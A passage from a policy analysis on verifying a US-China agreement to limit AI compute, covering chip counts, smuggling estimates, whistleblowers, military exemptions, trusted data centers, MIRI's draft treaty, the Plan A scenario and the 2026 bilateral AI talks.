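*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest limit, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. To find clusters above that limit, intelligence agencies and each country's own law enforcement would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, without depending on satellites. In a state-directed economy, the police could be asked to look for a cluster that their own government had hidden, and the work of foreign intelligence agencies would then matter most.

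### Counting chips

Another way to look for hidden clusters is to count the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those with a known owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes such a count from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten used it to set a rough limit on hidden compute:

| | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
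| Attributed to China, with no company named | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 |

About 4.5 million H100-equivalents are left after subtracting the chips traced to companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that total, which would be enough for 34 clusters at the reference case's threshold.

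Counts of AI compute are most complete for American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies publish accounts and have little reason to understate their purchases. Nearly all the compute that Washington would need to count to check a Chinese declaration is in the remaining 29%.

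### Estimates of smuggling

American export controls have created a market in smuggled Nvidia chips, and official sales records list these chips under the wrong country. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. To produce the estimate, CNAS simulated two smuggling routes through third countries thousands of times, basing order sizes on press reports where possible. As a rough comparison, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable.

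Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations, one based on chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells.

The first calculation starts from public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of it reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations,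 and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling nobody noticed. It assumes that investigators and journalists detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about 25%. If all the allegations were true, their 282,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 at the highest detection rate and 2.8 million at the lowest. Epoch AI lowers its estimate to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and reaches a median of 530,000.

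The calculation from dealers gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI took the method and some of the figures for it from CNAS, so the agreement between the two organizations' estimates for 2024 is weak confirmation of either.

Trade statistics provide some evidence independent of press reports. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could reflect smuggled AI servers, ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries classify goods. Chemical-weapons inspectors find mismatches in most of the trade they compare, so a gap like this justifies investigating but does not prove smuggling.

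Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Beijing's official total for the same date, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals about 1.6 million, which is near the bottom of that range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.7 million based on supply and about 2.8 million based on what Chinese companies seem to need, but the first figure includes capacity rented from Western cloud companies, and the second involves a lot of guesswork.

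The official total is therefore believable, but the test is very loose. The range from 1.5 to 2.8 million is 1.3 million wide, which equals about 45 clusters at the threshold. Beijing could leave out several clusters and its total would still be plausible.

### Why the remainder is only an upper limit

Most of the chips without a known owner are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners no one has made public. Epoch AI puts every chip that it cannot assign to a major company into the category "Other", along with chips from some smaller known owners, such as Tesla. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it has no definitive breakdown of this category.

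Accounting corrections can also change the remainder without any chips moving. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from "Other" because it had counted some of Oracle's chips both there and under Oracle, according to its *Changelog*. That is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained in total. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added its estimates of smuggled chips.

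The smuggled chips are also unlikely to be in one place. Press investigations described many small dealers, including one whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A cluster at the threshold would take about a hundred such orders. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve much larger quantities, so they are a better place for an inspector to start. If the allegations are true, each involved enough hardware for at least three such clusters.

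The limit of a million also has a weakness, because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. A company known to own 200,000 chips could keep 30,000 of them at an undeclared site, and in a state-directed economy the government could tell it to do so. Inspectors would therefore have to match each owner's purchases with the chips at its declared sites, even for chips that seemed accounted for.

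The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China, has tried to estimate how much AI compute China could deliberately hide. According to the result quoted in a reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence if it prepared for a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the same work more hopefully, as a way to track down 98.5% of existing chips.

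The median applies to a future with many times more compute than the world has now. Today, 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, or ten clusters at the threshold. The group argues in favor of a deal that a hidden project of this size would fall far behind the monitored ones. That is a reasonable argument for an agreement that aims to prevent a decisive lead, but it does not support one like the reference case, which requires each state to declare every cluster above a fixed size.

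### Chinese-made chips

Outsiders can count Nvidia's chips because Nvidia reports its sales and TSMC, which makes the chips, keeps its own records. Outsiders have no such records for chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces, so they must estimate the output.

The error in outsiders' estimates will grow with Chinese production. China's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, equal to about 9.9 million H100s. If outsiders misjudged that total by 5%, they would be off by almost 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 17 clusters at the threshold.

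Factory inspections could stop the error from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no country can currently make frontier AI chips at a secret factory, because these factories are too large and complex. If inspectors counted every chip leaving SMIC's factories from the day an agreement began, they would have to estimate only earlier production. Those older chips would also matter less each year as newer ones became faster. The first declaration would therefore be the hardest to check, and China would have a reason to build up its stock before signing.

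### People who know

Much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from people who talked. The Wall Street Journal contacted 25 of the more than 70 distributors it found online, and one broker described an order of 2,400 chips worth $120 million. These sellers had little to fear at home, because selling the chips is not illegal in China. But anyone who revealed a hidden state cluster would be exposing a secret of their own government, so the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling is probably too high for such a cluster.

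A hidden cluster needs engineers, electricians and guards. If 200 people understand what a site is for, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.05%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and people's decisions to speak are not independent, but the example shows why secrecy laws matter more than the number of staff. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could reveal them.

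Rewards might persuade some people to take the risk of reporting. CNAS recommends that Congress pay for reports of export violations, following the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Because each receives 10% to 30% of the penalty, their reports led to penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Such a program works well when a company hides something from a government that wants to know. It could help Washington find an undeclared American cluster, and Beijing could use one to find companies or cities that had misled it.

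If the Chinese government itself had hidden the cluster, only a foreign government or an international body would pay for the information. An employee who accepted the money could face spying charges under China's Counterespionage Law, and would need a way to leave the country, probably with family, before speaking.

Interviews have the same weakness, but inspectors can learn something even from people who are afraid to be honest. An engineer may repeat the official account of a site and still be unable to explain why it used so much power in March. Interviews are therefore most useful when inspectors already have a discrepancy to ask about, and much less useful for discovering an unsuspected site, because inspectors would not know whom to interview.

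Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without waiting for volunteers and combine the sources' reports with satellite images and intercepted messages. Koopmanschap and Barten say the smallest cluster such agencies could find is hard to estimate from public information. It might be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

American agencies may not yet have looked as hard as they could. In 2025 CNAS recommended making export enforcement a top intelligence priority. It also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. An agreement with China would give the US government a much stronger reason to fund the search.

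Advances in AI could help both sides. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap, fill the world with disinformation and possibly weaken the security of electronic messages. It concludes that human sources will become more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their contacts, a particular danger in a country with as much surveillance as China.

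Intelligence agencies can also report weapons that don't exist, as in Iraq in 2003, or discover real ones late, as with much of Syria's chemical program. Even a correct report may be hard to use, because showing the evidence to other members of an agreement could expose the person who supplied it.

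## What kind of agreement could a state-directed economy credibly join?

A state-directed economy could most credibly join an agreement that requires all chips to be counted, including the army's, but limits inspections of their use to civilian sites. A weaker agreement would rely almost entirely on the government's word. Stricter terms would leave fewer opportunities to cheat, but neither Beijing nor Washington has shown that it would accept them.

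| Design | What each state opens | Military clusters | What a cheater could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large runs | The date, developer and size of each run | Covered on paper only | A secret run of any size |
| Monitoring of declared civilian clusters | Commercial sites, to meters and inspectors | Exempt | Whatever the exempt chips can train |
| A data center that both sides trust | Evidence of what each monitored chip has computed | Possibly covered, since inspectors see only results | Work on chips with no monitoring equipment |
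| Near-total declaration | Nearly every chip, and the factories that make them | Covered | Work on the few chips that nobody finds |

### Advance notice of large runs

The least demanding design would require each government to tell the other before a training run above 10^26 FLOP begins. Governments already give such notice of missile tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so in 1988, and China gave the United States some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 2024.

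Satellites and radar can detect an unannounced missile launch but not a training run, so a government's failure to report a run would usually go unnoticed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has suggested that the compute supplier confirm each notice, but this would add little if the supplier and the ministry answered to the same officials. The main check would come later, if a company released a model that looked too capable for the runs its government had reported. That check would miss a model kept inside the army.

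Notice would still have some value. It would require little and give officials on both sides practice in handling each other's information. Keeping a run secret, which is otherwise legal, would also break a promise, so a leaked document about an unreported run would do its government more damage.

### Monitoring civilian clusters only

A more demanding agreement would let inspectors into commercial data centers but not military ones. In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman considers managed access to declared civilian clusters worthwhile, along with notifications, crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and conditional relief from export controls.

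China could start by declaring the 52 facilities that its officials have counted as holding more than 10,000 AI chips each. The locations and sizes of the largest US sites are mostly public, so the United States would have less to reveal about them, but its cloud companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors. Congress might add a right to refuse inspectors, as it did for chemical weapons inspections.

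A military exemption would let a government exempt a shared computing center by reclassifying it as military, without moving any chips. It would also protect undeclared clusters that inspectors found by other means. If satellite images revealed one, the government could reply that it was military, and the agreement would give nobody a way to test that claim.

### What a military exemption would allow

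If each state declared 90% of its AI compute and exempted the other 10% as military, China could exempt about 200,000 H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that it had about 2 million in total at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, the exempt chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for a single run 25 times the size of the reference case's threshold.

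The same percentage would allow much more on the American side, where five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 14.3 million H100-equivalents.

| | China | Five American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total H100-equivalents | 2 million | 14.3 million |
| Exempt 10% | 200,000 | 1.4 million |
| FLOP in a year on the exempt chips | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| Time needed for one run of 10^26 FLOP | Two weeks | Two days |
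| Largest exemption that rules out such a run within a year | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The comparison is rough, because some of the American companies' chips are abroad and other American companies own chips too. But it shows why Beijing would object to an exemption set as a percentage. An exemption small enough to rule out a 10^26 FLOP run within a year would have to stay below about 7,900 H100-equivalents on each side.

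Armies would use many of the exempt chips for other work, but if China's exempt chips spent only a tenth of their time on one training run, that run would reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 10% exemption is also plausible for the United States. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon plans for the US government would power about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the American total in the table, though only part of that capacity will be classified.

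### Counting military chips without watching them

An agreement could avoid a blanket exemption for military chips by counting them but keeping their use private. Each government would give the other a confidential list of its military sites and the number of chips at each. Inspectors would count chips as they left the factories, and the two governments would agree on how many could go to their militaries. This allowance would be the same number of H100-equivalents for both sides, so that neither could get a larger allowance by having more chips overall.

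Suppose the allowance were 200,000 H100-equivalents. Each side could still train large models in secret, but the other would know that those chips could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40% of peak speed. If inspectors found a cluster that was on neither the civilian nor the military list, it would be a violation, and the government could no longer excuse it by calling the site military.

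The main difficulty is the starting figure, because estimates of China's present stock range from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a gap more than six times the allowance. The count would become more convincing as new chips from monitored factories replaced older ones. Washington would also have to accept a limit on its own military compute and give Beijing a list of classified sites. The 1987 missile treaty and its successors included exchanges of information about military bases, but the intelligence agencies that use classified data centers are more secretive than missile forces.

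### Data centers that both sides trust

States could learn how chips are used, as well as how many there are, if both sides trusted the same machines to examine the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose that each state install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its data centers, and that the states create a shared data center, which both have checked, to run computations without revealing the secrets in them. For example, the shared center could repeat a sample of a declared training run and report only whether the results matched.

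Harack and colleagues designed their schemes to work even if developers can spread a run over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. In principle, military clusters would therefore need no exemption, which would suit an economy where civilian and military work run on the same chips. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, but China could do this only by separating work that fusion was meant to combine.

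Both governments would have to allow equipment vetted by the other into their most sensitive buildings. Neither has agreed to anything similar for AI. The scheme also has a gap that better cryptography cannot close, because a shared data center can be used to check only the evidence sent to it. A government that wanted to cheat would run the secret work on chips with no monitoring hardware, so the scheme still needs a reliable count of chips.

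Sharing machines for a joint project would be easier to verify. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool AI resources verifiable today, because members of an international institution can usually see what it does with their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched on its members' core interests. A joint AI project would let China and the United States clearly see the chips they had contributed, but not the chips each kept.

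Engineers could start building a trusted data center before any treaty exists. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a government-industry consortium coordinate construction of a fully verifiable one in the United States. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without those countries' help. Beijing would have little reason to trust a center that Americans had built alone, so Chinese engineers would need to take part early for it to be more than a prototype.

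### Gathering nearly all chips in monitored sites

Two proposals would leave almost no compute outside monitoring. The stricter one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and could admit other powerful states later.

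The limit on unmonitored chips fits the ban on large runs well. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a small group could secretly complete a run that needs approval but not one that the treaty bans. A cheater would need about 80 H100s to break the ban within a year, which is far too few for satellites to find.

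The main rules make no exception for armies, so China and the United States would both have to admit foreign inspectors to any site where their forces kept more than a handful of chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features would later make fewer inspections necessary.

The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI algorithms. This part would rely much more on honesty, because compliance would be checked partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which work poorly where employees fear their own government. Scher and colleagues accept that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information might be exposed. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest reaching the final terms in stages.

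The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes letting AI development continue under joint supervision. Its recommended course, Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centers called "whitesites", which auditors from the other country could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together.

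*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A. It reports that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare. This differs from the AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5%, which is an estimate of the share of existing chips that the two governments could trace. The summary also reports that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

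The untraced remainder would equal about ten clusters at the reference case's threshold today. Plan A accepts this risk because a hidden project would be much smaller than the open ones. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The hidden project would fall behind because it would have about a two-hundredth of the open projects' compute. This argument is weaker if a hidden project can use algorithms that the open projects have given up, which is one reason the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress.

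A government could also cheat openly, by expelling the auditors and keeping the chips. Gathering a country's compute in a few large sites would make this easier. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's newest capacity if the deal collapses, either with remote switches or by placing the data centers in third countries. American companies might build in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese companies in Canada. Friedman warns that a government might be tempted to seize or sabotage such exposed sites during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia would have interests of their own.

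### Friedman's objection to Plan A

One of Friedman's objections is that Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. It requires that the United States can reorganize privately owned data centers within a few years and that outsiders can audit China. China can direct companies, land and power quickly, but is poorly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure about military sites. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but much less ability to command its companies.

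The American record supports Friedman. The order requiring reports of large clusters lasted less than 15 months, and the federal energy agency withdrew its survey of cryptocurrency miners after the miners sued. China's record is more mixed. Beijing has admitted chemical inspectors for decades, and in 2022 it opened its auditors' files to American regulators when Chinese companies risked expulsion from American stock exchanges. But both cases concerned mostly civilian activity, and Plan A would need the same openness for the army's chips.

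Friedman thinks Plan A's fundamental mistake is to confuse a shared interest in avoiding disaster with a bargain that both sides would have reason to keep. Verification cannot settle how to divide the gains. The plan would give Chinese companies time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing but would be hard for Washington to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic expects that trying to carry out the plan would not achieve its goals.

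Plan A's supporters concede much of what Friedman says about the United States. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is "deliberately a bit optimistic" about government choices and assumes that the government follows the recommendations. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the plan, says that only America gets this generous treatment and that other countries are supposed to behave realistically. China would agree because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. This explains why Beijing might sign, but does not show that China would open military sites or that Washington would offer a tie.

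*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers one of the plan's critics at length, but the plan's authors do not appear to have replied to Friedman. They have not claimed that success is likely. According to Friedman, individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of occurring, and their own analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

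The smaller steps that Friedman prefers are more politically realistic, but two of them, notifications and access to civilian clusters only, would leave Washington relying heavily on Beijing's word about everything else. Adding a count of military chips would reduce that reliance without requiring either army to reveal what it uses the chips for.

### The US-China talks of 2026

None of the AI talks between Washington and Beijing is known to have covered declarations of compute. The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials welcomed the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument could reinforce some Chinese officials' suspicion that inspections would serve American intelligence.

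China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But in parallel announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used "AI". Neither quoted statement mentions chips, clusters or training runs.

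Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

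Trump and Xi agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that month that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment concerns how armies use AI, and neither army would have to reveal any chips to make it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check than a chip count. The two leaders still disagreed on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

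By early December neither government appeared to have published the results of the exchange due in November. If the dialogue takes up the assessment of models before deployment, officials will need a rule for which models to assess. One option would be a threshold in FLOP, which could lead to advance notice of the largest training runs. The incident channel could carry those notices, but the two governments would need a separate agreement to begin counting chips.
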